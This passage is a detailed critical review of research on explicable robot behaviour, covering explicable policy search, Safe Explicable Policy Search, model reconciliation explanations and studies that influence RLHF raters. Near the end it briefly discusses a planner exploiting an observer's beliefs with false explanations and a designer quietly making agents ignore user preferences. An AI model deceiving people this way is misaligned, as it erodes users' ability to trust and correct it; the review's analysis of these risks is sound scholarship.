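D3 and D4 are more informative as a pair because the observer holds the same belief in both, expecting the agent to take the sandy route, and only the truth about the sand differs. In D3, the agent would probably have got stuck in the sand, so it crossed the ice instead. In D4, the sand only slowed it down, so it took the sandy route and accepted a slightly lower return. Always deferring to the observer would have led to failure in D3, while ignoring her in D4 would have gained about one point but surprised her.

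Gong and Zhang tuned λ by hand for each task, choosing values that would show how their method's behaviour differs from that of the other methods. They report only that these values lay between 2.0 and 2.8. If D3 had a lower λ than D4, the agent's change of route was partly due to that manual choice.

The agent earned 1.93 less than SAC in D1, 1.58 less in D2 and 0.90 less in D4, roughly the penalty for one or two extra steps, which suggests that being explicable reduces returns only slightly. But in D3 it earned 2.33 more than SAC, which should not happen if SAC had found the best policy for r_A, because the table also measures returns by r_A. With 100 test runs per method, luck in the test runs cannot explain a gap that large. SAC had probably not finished learning, or had learned less well in that training run. The same could be true in the other tasks, where the differences are smaller.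 Gong and Zhang do not report how many times they trained each agent, and their standard deviations describe only the variation between test runs.

The agent that learned only from the observer's answers did badly in every domain, but her false beliefs only partly explain this. In D3, an agent that learned her expectation perfectly would head into the sand and get stuck. In D1 and D2, she expects a safe path to the goal, so an agent that learned this perfectly would earn nearly as much as SAC. The agent earned only 74.51 in D1 and 23.28 in D2, so it must have learned her expectation poorly. Gong and Zhang attribute this to the difficulty of learning from comparisons when rewards are rare or come late. They also plotted the learned surrogate on each map and found it too uncertain to guide an agent alone, but useful when added to r_A. Running this baseline with an observer who had accurate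 beliefs would have separated the effect of false beliefs from that of poor learning.

### An accurate observer, and a range of λ

Gong and Zhang ran explicable policy search with an accurate observer. In all four tasks, it took the same routes as SAC and reached similar returns, perhaps slightly sooner. They attribute the faster learning to the surrogate, which now pointed the agent in the right direction.

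This result agrees with the objective, under which the agent gives up almost nothing by meeting an accurate observer's expectations. The agent kept to SAC's routes when the observer had no false beliefs, so if normalising u_H rewards longer routes at all, the effect was too small to matter here. The detours in D1 and D2 are therefore more likely to come from the observer's fear of the pit than from the normalisation.

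In a separate test, Gong and Zhang varied λ from 0 to 3. In every task, low values produced paths close to SAC's, and high values produced paths close to the observer's expectation. This is how λ should work, but it also means that the agent's decision in D3 depended on the designer's choice of λ, and a high enough value would push the agent towards the sand. The results are drawings of paths, without returns or explicability scores, so a reader cannot tell how much return the agent loses as λ increases or at what value it changes routes.

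### What is in the explicability column?

Besides returns, Gong and Zhang report an explicability score for every method and task. They say they calculated it from the formula for negative Kullback–Leibler divergence, using the simulated observer's true model. A score calculated this way cannot exceed 0, yet most of the published scores are around 90.

The next table shows these scores. The number in brackets is how far each one lies below the corresponding return.

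| Task | SAC | Explicable policy search | Policy shaping | Answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 92.57 (4.89) | 94.87 (0.66) | 89.17 (4.74) | 73.01 (1.50) |
| D2 | 91.00 (4.65) | 92.10 (1.97) | 90.66 (4.89) | 20.94 (2.34) |
| D3 | 91.88 (2.59) | 94.72 (2.08) | −181.46 (2.70) | −50.79 (0.03) |
| D4 | 90.77 (2.50) | 92.17 (0.20) | 90.11 (0.00) | 26.49 (0.03) |

Returns range from about −179 to 97, yet every score is within 4.89 of its return. The unspecified constant in the printed formula cannot explain this closeness, because it would raise every score in a task by the same amount, which would not make the scores follow the returns.

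Gong's dissertation does not resolve the matter, because its separate tables for returns and explicability scores contain identical numbers, including the standard deviations. Gong writes that explicable policy search had the highest explicability score in every task, but the table shows a higher score for SAC in D1, D2 and D4. The second table is presumably a copying error.

One possible explanation is that the published score is the whole objective, the return minus a penalty for unexpected behaviour. The numbers in brackets would then be the penalties, and they fit the routes fairly well. In D3, explicable policy search and SAC both cross the ice and have similar penalties (2.08 and 2.59). In D4, explicable policy search takes the expected route over the sand and its penalty falls to 0.20, while SAC's stays at 2.50. On this reading, explicable policy search was the most explicable method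 in D1 and D2, but the agent that learned from answers alone was more explicable in D3 and D4, as was policy shaping in D4.

This is only a guess, and the 0.00 for policy shaping is evidence against it, because an agent with continuous movements is unlikely to match an observer's expectations exactly. The column could also be the return that each policy would earn if the observer's beliefs were true. In either case, the return makes up most of the score, so the column does not show that explicable policy search was the most explicable method in all four tasks. The drawn paths are better evidence that the observer's expectations influenced the agent, although they do not measure how much.

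Even a correct score might have shown only small differences. Gong and Zhang attribute SAC's high scores to the fact that their simulated observers did not believe the agent was much more erratic than it was. The observers' beliefs in these tasks were therefore only mildly wrong, and a stronger fear of the pit or the ice would have been a harder test of the method.

### Was policy shaping a fair opponent?

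Policy shaping is the only competitor that uses both the engineered reward and the observer's answers. It multiplies two policies together. In D3, those policies earned 94.47 and −50.76 on their own, but the combined policy earned −178.76. Gong and Zhang explain this with an example in which two policies disagree about two actions. If one policy gives the actions probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 and the other gives 0.9 and 0.1, both products are 0.09. After rescaling, each action has a probability of 0.5, so the agent chooses at random. They say this happens whatever the value of λ.

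That is true only if both policies have equal weight. A designer could raise the observer's probabilities to a power w before multiplying. With w = 0.5, the combined probabilities in the example become 0.25 and 0.75, which favours the task. With w = 2, they become 0.9 and 0.1, which favours the observer. Gong and Zhang concede in their supplement that such a weight could arguably achieve a similar balance, but maintain that policy shaping is ill-posed when the two policies differ greatly. They did not test a weighted version, so they adjusted a parameter for each task in explicable policy search but had no equivalent parameter to adjust in policy shaping, its closest competitor.

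A better argument for their conclusion is that policy shaping multiplies the probabilities of single actions, so the agent may choose between routes again at every step. The ideal solution to their own objective is also a product, p_H(τ) · exp(R(τ)/λ), and it too can give the ice and sand routes equal probability. But it multiplies scores for whole trajectories, so the agent picks one route and completes it.

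For example, an agent might have to cross six cells of ice, with one policy giving a probability of 0.9 to moving forward and the other giving 0.9 to moving back. With equal weights, the agent is equally likely to move forward or back, and if it can't go back beyond its starting cell, it needs 36 steps on average instead of six. With w = 0.5, it moves forward three times out of four and needs between 10 and 11 steps on average. A weight therefore removes most of the wandering in this example, but the designer has to avoid values at which the two policies nearly cancel out.

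Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, had designed the method for a different kind of person. She labels single actions "right" or "wrong", she knows which action is best, and each label agrees with the best policy with probability C. If an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is right is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, one "right" label gives 0.8 and two give 0.94. With C = 0.5, the result is always 0.5, so the person has no influence. The original method therefore already had a way to weight her advice.

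Multiplying is the correct way to combine two independent sources of evidence about which action is best. An observer who thinks that the agent slips on ice does not provide independent evidence, because her errors are all in the same direction. With C = 0.8, ten of her labels would make policy shaping almost certain that a safe route is wrong. This is a better objection to policy shaping than the example with 0.1 and 0.9, and it would still apply if the designer added a weight.

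### The baseline that adds the two rewards

The experiments lack an obvious baseline, an agent trained on r_A + λ · u_H without the additional entropy terms. Gong and Zhang say that they could not give SAC or the preference learner both signals because the two have different formats. But their own method turns the answers into a numerical reward and adds it to r_A, and SAC could have used the same sum. Griffith and colleagues had included a baseline of this kind, which converted a person's labels into numbers and added them to the task reward. In their tests on two simple video games, with a simulated teacher whose mistakes were random, policy shaping did better than this baseline in seven of eight comparisons.

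Comparing explicable policy search with the plain sum would have shown whether deriving the method from the divergence matters in practice. SAC already includes the policy entropy, so the main difference would be the environment entropy. D1 and D2 are of little use for testing this term because their true dynamics are equally noisy everywhere, so it adds the same amount to every step. It could affect the agent's route mainly in D3 and D4, if sand and ice differ in predictability.

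In an experiment on safety constraints in *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025) trained an agent on the plain sum, without the entropies, as their version of explicable policy search. The agent's return on the task was unstable over three training runs, even at the best value of λ. They did not compare it with the full objective, so the experiment does not show whether the entropies would have helped. They also say that tuning λ and the weight of the entropies takes careful trial and error, because reward and entropy are on different scales.

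### Braking on a sleety road

The driving study was meant to test the method on a false belief that people really hold. A simulated car follows another in the same highway lane at the same speed, and the car in front suddenly slows down. The following car can accelerate, brake, do nothing or steer left or right. Braking works well on a dry road but not on a sleety one, where changing lanes is the better response.

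Gong and Zhang expected people to misjudge this because of availability bias, the tendency to overestimate how likely something is if examples of it come to mind easily. Most drivers have far more memories of brakes working than of brakes failing.

They recruited 15 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to train the agents and excluded one who had approved of a clip of a collision. The study then went through these steps:

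1. Participants rated the importance of four features of driving from 1 to 5. Distance to the car in front averaged 4.57, staying in lane 3.78, average speed 3.42 and speed relative to nearby cars 3.28. These averages became the weights in r_A.
2. They watched the car brake on a normal road.
3. The researchers told them that the road was now sleety, showed them clips in which braking worked to different degrees, and asked which clip matched their expectations.
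4. They compared pairs of driving clips, and the learners used their answers.

In step 3, 12 of the 14 participants chose a clip in which the car slowed down effectively. The sample is small, but it is large enough to conclude that most such people would make this mistake (95% confidence interval 57% to 98%). The result does not show that availability bias caused the mistake. The participants had just watched a video of successful braking and may have assumed that this car brakes well. Some may also have trusted its anti-lock brakes or never driven on sleet. To test for availability bias, the researchers would have had to vary what came to mind, for example by showing some participants a skid first.

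It is also unclear which question participants answered in step 4. The method requires data on which clip they expected more, and the main paper describes the question that way, but the supplement states that participants chose the behaviour they preferred. The supplement also states that the researchers picked the pairs by hand, whereas the main paper describes active selection.

When the car in front slowed down on the sleety road, SAC changed lane immediately. The agent that had learned from answers alone braked, stayed in its lane and came dangerously close to the other car. Explicable policy search, with λ set to 2.0, braked first and then changed lane. New participants, who knew that the road was sleety, rated all three agents from 1 to 10.

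| | Explicable policy search | SAC | Answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating (standard deviation) | 7.6 (2.4) | 5.0 (2.3) | 5.9 (2.2) |
| Average return | 11.0 | 11.9 | 9.6 |

Explicable policy search kept 92% of SAC's return and received the highest rating. Gong and Zhang report 11 valid responses and a significant difference among the three ratings (analysis of variance, F(2, 30) = 3.665, p = 0.037). Gong's dissertation reports the same averages and standard deviations but 15 valid responses. The F statistic matches 11 responses, because 33 ratings in three groups give 30 degrees of freedom within groups, whereas 45 ratings would give 42.

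This test assumes that the three groups of ratings come from different people, but each participant rated all three agents. The p-value of 0.037 is therefore unreliable. An analysis for repeated ratings would account for participants who give high marks to everything and so raise all three averages. It might well produce a smaller p-value, so the error does not mean that the effect is absent.

The test also shows only that the three averages are not all equal. If we accept the assumption of separate groups and compare the agents in pairs, the gap of 2.6 between explicable policy search and SAC has a p-value of about 0.01. The gap of 1.7 between explicable policy search and the agent that learned from answers alone has a p-value of about 0.09, before any correction for multiple comparisons. The study therefore gives reasonable evidence that people liked the explicable policy search agent better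 than one that ignored their expectations, but only weak evidence that adding the engineered reward made them like it more.

The raters also did not say how expected each manoeuvre was. They may have rated explicable policy search highly because it matched their expectations, or because braking before changing lane looks careful to anyone, whatever they believe about sleet. In this scenario, the explicable manoeuvre and the cautious one are nearly the same. Asking raters how surprising each clip was, as well as how good it was, would have helped to separate these two explanations.

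Gong and Zhang give another argument that the raters were biased. SAC's manoeuvre earns the highest return under the weights from step 1 but received the lowest rating, so they infer that the raters overestimated the brakes. But the weights came from other people, who were thinking of driving in general, and cover only four features, none of which describes how abruptly the car moves. A passenger who knows exactly how slippery the road is may still dislike a sudden swerve, and r_A would then omit something she wants.

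## When should the agent meet a mistaken expectation, override it or correct it?

On a sleety road, the simulated car briefly met people's mistaken expectation by braking, then overrode it by changing lane. It did not correct their belief that the brakes would work. A robot whose observer wrongly fears ice has the same three options: it can meet her expectation by taking the sand, override it by crossing the ice, or correct it by helping her find out that the ice is safe.

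Taking the sand requires no communication and is reasonable if the detour is short. Crossing the ice is better if following her expectation would be dangerous or would ruin the task. Correcting her belief could give the robot the better route without surprising her, but it takes up her time, and it works only if she wants the robot off the ice because of a mistaken belief and not simply as a preference.

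### Meeting the expectation within limits

Explicable policy search does not prevent an agent from acting dangerously to meet a user's expectation if λ is high enough. Hanni and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car joining a motorway. The user expects it to merge as fast as it can, while the car would save energy by slowing down and waiting for a large gap. A minimum-distance rule would prevent collisions, but the car might still brake and accelerate hard to get into small gaps. A better compromise is to speed up and slow down gently until a larger gap appears.

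Their method, Safe Explicable Policy Search (SEPS), looks for the policy that has

the highest expected total of u_H, such that

expected total of r_A ≥ d₀

expected total of each safety cost Cᵢ ≤ dᵢ

All the totals are averages under the true dynamics, with later steps discounted. The designer chooses d₀, the lowest task return she will accept, and a limit dᵢ for each safety cost, such as the number of collisions. Within these limits, the agent does what the observer most expects. Hanni and colleagues assume that someone has already learned u_H, so their experiments do not test how errors in people's comparisons affect the result.

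SEPS leaves out the two entropy terms because they would need their own weights. The agent therefore aims for the most expected trajectory it can produce, rather than matching how often the observer expects each trajectory. If the observer expects a robot to pass a table on the left 60% of the time, the robot will always pass on the left. The unknown constant in u_H may still reward the agent for taking longer than necessary, and only discounting and the limits would restrain this.

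To train the agent, Hanni and colleagues adapt constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an existing algorithm that improves a policy in small steps.

1. It estimates how a small change in the policy would affect the totals of u_H, r_A and the safety cost.
2. It chooses the change with the largest predicted gain in u_H that keeps the other totals within their limits. The new policy must also stay close to the old one, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, because the estimates are accurate only for small changes.
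3. If the current policy already breaks a limit, perhaps because an earlier estimate was wrong, the algorithm ignores u_H for the moment and moves the policy back towards that limit.

The limits apply from the start of training, which matters for a physical robot that could break something while it learns. The original algorithm has an exact formula for the best step only when there is a single constraint. SEPS needs at least two, one for the task and one for safety, so Hanni and colleagues derived the formula for that case.

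### A hard limit or a fixed weight

Hanni and colleagues object that tuning λ takes trial and error and that a fixed weight cannot guarantee that the agent does its task, since a large enough gain in explicability can make up for any loss of task reward. A minimum return is easier to interpret than a weight.

In the ice and sand example, the ice returns 6, the sand returns 2, and the observer gives the ice trip a log-probability 6.69 lower than the sand trip. If the designer requires an average return of at least 4, the best SEPS policy takes the ice half the time. It would still do so if the observer's fear widened the gap to 20, because the required return does not depend on how strongly she expects the sand. By contrast, a robot trained on r_A + 0.5 · u_H would take the ice at a gap of 6.69 but switch to the sand at any gap above 8.

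A hard limit works less well when the expectation is weak. If the observer favours the sand by only 0.01, the SEPS robot still takes the sand half the time. It gives up 2 points of return on average and is hardly any more explicable, whereas the robot with the fixed weight would always take the ice. A designer could avoid both problems by keeping λ and adding a minimum return, but would then have to choose two numbers.

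SEPS also uses a weight, in effect. At each update, CPO calculates a factor and multiplies the predicted effect on task return by it. The factor is zero while the return is safely above d₀ and positive when the limit starts to bind. The designer sets d₀, and the algorithm adjusts the weight during training to meet that limit.

The limits apply to averages, so a policy with a safety cost of 0 in nine runs and 25 in the tenth would satisfy a limit of 2.5, even though the tenth run might be a disaster. Hanni and colleagues acknowledge that single runs can break a stricter standard, and suggest adding a shield, a separate check that blocks unsafe actions. Limits on safety and return can also conflict, so the search finds no acceptable policy. The designer then has to accept a lower return, but Hanni and colleagues do not specify how much lower.

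### SEPS in simulation and on a robot arm

In the first simulated task, a robot had to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. The user did not know these areas were dangerous and thought some boxes in the way were fragile.

| What the agent was trained on | What it did |
|---|---|
| Task reward alone | Took the shortest path and pushed a box aside |
| u_H alone | Avoided the boxes but entered hazardous areas |
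| r_A + 2 · u_H | Avoided the boxes but entered hazardous areas |
| SEPS | Avoided both and reached the goal efficiently |

The three competitors had no information about the safety cost, so their violations mostly show that an agent must be given a safety requirement before it can meet one. Hanni and colleagues also report that SEPS did better than all three on both the task reward and u_H. The task reward result is surprising, because an agent trained on that reward alone has no limits to satisfy and should earn the most. The competitors used a different training algorithm, which may account for some of the gap. The paper presents the results as learning curves averaged over three runs, without a table of final values.

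The second task is a fairer test because every agent had the same safety limit and trained with CPO. The robot had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles, and it could press two buttons on the way. The designer's reward favoured pressing buttons but penalised moving away from the goal. The user expected the robot to press both buttons first. Hanni and colleagues set the minimum return at 0 and the maximum collision cost at 2.5.

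Without a minimum return, the agent pressed both buttons and earned little task reward. SEPS pressed only the nearer one. An agent trained on r_A + 3 · u_H, with the safety limit but no minimum return, also pressed the nearer button, but it wandered and earned less task reward than SEPS. This supports the minimum return over that weight, but Hanni and colleagues report no other weights for this task, so a better one may exist.

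Hanni and colleagues then had a UR5 robot arm hand cups to someone setting a table. The user expected each cup close to him, but reaching that far could knock over a glass in front of the robot. When trained only on its own task, the arm put the cup down next to the glass. When it followed only the user's expectation, it tipped the glass over (the researchers had substituted an empty plastic bottle). With a weighted sum and a safety limit, it picked up the glass, moved it aside and placed the cup near the user. SEPS nudged the glass aside and placed the cup near the user in fewer movements. The researchers give no measurements or user ratings for this experiment, so it shows that the method can run on a real robot but not that people find the result more explicable.

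### Whose reward should prevail?

In the button task, the user expects the robot to press both buttons, but the designer's penalty for detours prevents this. The user is not mistaken about anything, yet SEPS overrides her expectation just as it overrides a false belief about a hazard, because u_H does not distinguish between the two.

Gong and Zhang argue that the engineered reward must stay in the objective even if the agent can estimate the user's reward, r_H, perfectly, because people are biased and misunderstand the domain. Misunderstanding the domain is not a sufficient reason. An agent that knew r_H exactly could plan with r_H and the true dynamics, and the user's fear of ice would not affect it. Their argument holds only if there is a reason to distrust r_H itself, as with a passenger who asks for a speed that she would later regret.

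The agent has a stronger reason to override a user's expectation when other people's interests are at stake. Gong and Zhang describe a self-driving car that adapts to its owner's feedback but still has to meet standard operating requirements for safety and comfort. How late the car brakes also affects drivers in the next lane, but they don't give feedback, so even a perfect estimate of the owner's reward would leave out their interests.

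The designer's reward may be wrong too. Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons partly because nobody could write a satisfactory reward for a backflip, and the weights in the driving study left out how abruptly the car moves. A user's disagreement can be evidence of such an omission, and an agent that treats it as bias ignores that evidence. It therefore seems sensible to reserve hard limits for requirements that the designer could justify to the user, such as avoiding collisions, and to give the user more influence over style. SEPS could support this division because it already separates safety costs from the task reward, but Hanni and colleagues place a limit on the whole task reward.

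An override may look like a fault to the person watching. *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (2025), which is about detecting robot errors in conversation, counts any departure from the system's design or the user's mental model as an error. By this definition, a robot that correctly crosses the ice against the user's expectation has made an error. The definition helps identify when people are confused, but a robot trained only to avoid such errors would defer to every false belief the user holds.

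Gong and Zhang warn that someone could misuse their method to make agents ignore human preferences. A company could easily do this by setting λ close to zero, or d₀ in SEPS close to the best possible return, while continuing to collect comparisons that hardly affect the agent. Users could not easily tell this apart from a justified override. Gong and Zhang also say that a deployed system would need to explain to the user why it ignored her preferences. The explanation would give her a chance to object if the designer had mistaken a wish for a bias.

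### Explaining the difference

An agent can also keep its best plan and tell the observer something that makes that plan look best to her too. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) calls this model reconciliation. It defines an explanation as a set of changes to the observer's model of the agent, all of them true in the agent's own model. An explanation is complete if, after the changes, no other plan looks better to her.

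One example is a Fetch robot, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically. A human who doesn't know this sees no reason for the robot to tuck its arm before it carries a block across the room. The shortest complete explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm.

This explanation can stop working when she learns more. If she finds out that moving also requires a lowered torso, she will expect a separate action for that and find the plan odd again. The agent can avoid this with a longer explanation, telling her that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further true information can undo it.

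To find the shortest complete explanation, their algorithm starts from the human's model and tries sets of corrections, smallest first, until the robot's plan is optimal in the corrected model. They tested it on human models made by randomly deleting parts of the robot's model. In a block-stacking domain with ten differences, the shortest complete explanations contained two or three corrections, and the monotonic ones contained three to five. On one problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten.

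That work had no human participants, and it assumes that the robot already has the human's model and that the human plans perfectly. A follow-up with the same main title, by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), tested such explanations in a simulated search and rescue task. Twenty-seven participants with outdated maps supervised a robot in a damaged building. For each of 12 maps, they saw the robot's route and judged whether it was the best one. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and gave up 5 for an explanation, which marked changes on their map.

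Participants who asked for an explanation mostly reached the right conclusion. The researchers also compared what the robot had to explain with the cost of its route.

| Robot's plan | Average number of corrections | Average cost of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Best in reality | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| Best on the participant's map | None | 16 |

Meeting the expectation in full nearly tripled the cost. A single correction reduced the cost by 7.5, and the remaining corrections, 1.5 on average, reduced it by only another 3, so even a brief explanation may provide most of the benefit. These averages come from different mixes of maps, which may account for some of the difference.

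Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the plan was the best one on their own map. The researchers attribute this to scoring that encouraged caution and to the difficulty of working out the best route. Planning for a perfectly rational observer therefore does not guarantee that a real one will find the plan obvious. Participants also differed in how often they asked and seemed to fall into a cautious group and a less cautious one, so a single trade-off between explaining and conforming may not suit everyone.

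Choosing what to explain, and when, is also difficult. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that there can be several shortest explanations, and that users value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) cites evidence that people want explanations more after errors or unexpected behaviour than after routine success, and points out that robots still lack ways to adapt as users' expectations change. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), people described the explanations they would expect from three household robots, and the more human-like the robot, the more their answers referred to mental capacities. An explanation that suits a plain delivery robot may therefore seem wrong coming from a humanoid.

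Explicable policy search could not generate explanations like these, because u_H combines the observer's beliefs with her wishes. GeReL and PrefBias estimate T_H separately, but a dislike of ice may appear in their estimates as a fear of falling. An explanation could help tell the two apart. If an observer learns that the robot never slips and still rejects clips of it on ice, she probably dislikes ice. None of the studies described here tried this.

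An agent that can model an observer's beliefs well enough to correct them can also exploit them, so the rule that every correction must be true is important. Chakraborti and colleagues note that without this rule, a planner could choose a false explanation that makes its plan look good. They acknowledge serious ethical concerns about this but also treat white lies as a topic for research.

### Changing how raters answer

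Designers can also intervene earlier, while people are comparing clips. The experiments in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* shifted raters towards judging by partial return or by regret, without trying to change what they wanted. In eight of ten comparisons with a control group, the influenced raters' answers also led to better learned rewards, though the researchers judged this from plots, without a statistical test. In one case, training people to judge by partial return brought their answers closer to that preference model, but the learned rewards became worse. The researchers attributed this to how little such answers can reveal about the reward.

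The simplest intervention replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a more specific question. With nine people per version, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly but significantly towards partial return, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not move them significantly towards regret.

The wording of a question can also backfire. In another version of the game, tunnels carried the vehicle to random places, so a good decision could turn out badly. The researchers asked ten people which path they would prefer "to start with", hoping they would judge each clip by its rewards and by how much it had improved the vehicle's position. The only significant change was towards judging by regret, which depends on the decision rather than on where the vehicle ended up.

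These raters had learned the true dynamics, so the experiments did not test whether a different question helps people with false beliefs. In theory, it could. In the ice and sand example, the observer's false belief affects her choice between whole trips only if she judges the decision, so a question about outcomes would exclude her fear of falling from the data without correcting it. Such a question would defeat the purpose of explicable policy search, since it would remove the expectation that the agent is supposed to learn.

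Raters can also receive better information about the agent before they start. Dandekar and colleagues found that a video of a crash made people's later choices more cautious, so a video of what the agent can do might make raters' beliefs more accurate. Telling raters a fact may not be enough, because most participants in the driving study expected the brakes to work even after the researchers told them about the sleet.

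### Beliefs that change while a person watches

An observer can learn about a robot from its actions, without explanation. Hanni and Zhang (2021), in *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*, give the example of a robot that collects valuables from a burning building. The observer doesn't know that heat can damage the robot. If it begins by avoiding a long corridor near the fire, she may work this out, and a later detour around the flames will make sense. The robot's most efficient plan also avoids the corridor, but later it cuts through a short passage beside the fire, which would confuse her again.

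Their planner considers several models of the robot that the observer might hold. After each action, it uses Bayes' rule to shift probability towards the models in which that action is sensible. The score of a plan with T actions is

(1/T) · Σₜ Σ_M bₜ(M) · P(action t | M)

where bₜ(M) is the probability of model M after the observer has seen action t. The planner then weighs this score against the cost of the plan. Because bₜ already takes account of action t, the score gives some credit to an action that surprises the observer but makes sense to her immediately afterwards.

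Hanni and Zhang tested the idea with 60 people, who watched a taxi choose four guests to pick up. Distant guests paid double. The researchers told participants that it was early morning, to suggest light traffic, but traffic was heavy. Each participant saw one of three schedules and estimated the traffic after each pick-up.

| Schedule | Guests collected | Payoff | Explicability score | What participants came to believe |
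|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best payoff | Two distant, two near | 5.2 | 0.123 | Mixed |
| Expected in light traffic | Four distant | −2.4 | 0.161 | Light traffic |
| Allows for changing beliefs | One distant, three near | 4.2 | 0.143 | Heavy traffic |

The schedule that allowed for changing beliefs kept about 80% of the best payoff and left participants with an accurate belief about the traffic. Participants also reported less mental effort with it than with the best-payoff schedule (p = 0.016). The evidence that it took less effort than the expected schedule was weaker (p = 0.064).

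This experiment made learning easy for participants because they knew that the taxi had up-to-date traffic information that might influence its choices, and the researchers drew their attention to the traffic by asking about it at every step. Someone casually watching a household robot may not infer anything from its detours.

### Does acting as expected preserve the mistake?

The people who saw the expected schedule continued to believe that traffic was light, which suggests that an agent can sustain a false belief by conforming to it. Gong and Zhang did not measure whether their own agents affected observers' beliefs. The taxi study covers only four pick-ups, so the long-term effect remains debatable.

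If the robot always avoids the ice to match an observer's expectation, she never sees it cross safely. If she believes that the robot knows the terrain, its avoidance may even strengthen her fear. Suppose an observer is 90% sure that the ice is safe and thinks the robot usually takes the better route. She would expect it to take the sand 99.8% of the time if the ice is dangerous, and 1.8% of the time if it is safe. By Bayes' rule, a single trip over the sand raises the probability she gives to danger from 10% to 86%. A robot that takes the sand to please one nervous observer could therefore mislead another who correctly believed the ice was safe.

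By the same reasoning, a single crossing is very informative. If she starts 90% sure the ice is dangerous and then sees the robot choose it and arrive safely, her estimate of the probability of danger falls to about 1%. Real people would probably change their minds more slowly, especially if they doubt the robot knows what it is doing.

If one crossing did convince her, the robot would lose by surprising her on the first trip but more than make up for it on the second. With λ = 1, the first crossing raises the return by 4 but lowers explicability by 6.69, a net loss of 2.69 compared with taking the sand. On the second trip she expects the ice, and the robot gains at least 4. Explicable policy search and SEPS both treat her expectation as fixed, so neither would count this gain, and the robot could keep taking the sand for as long as she watched.
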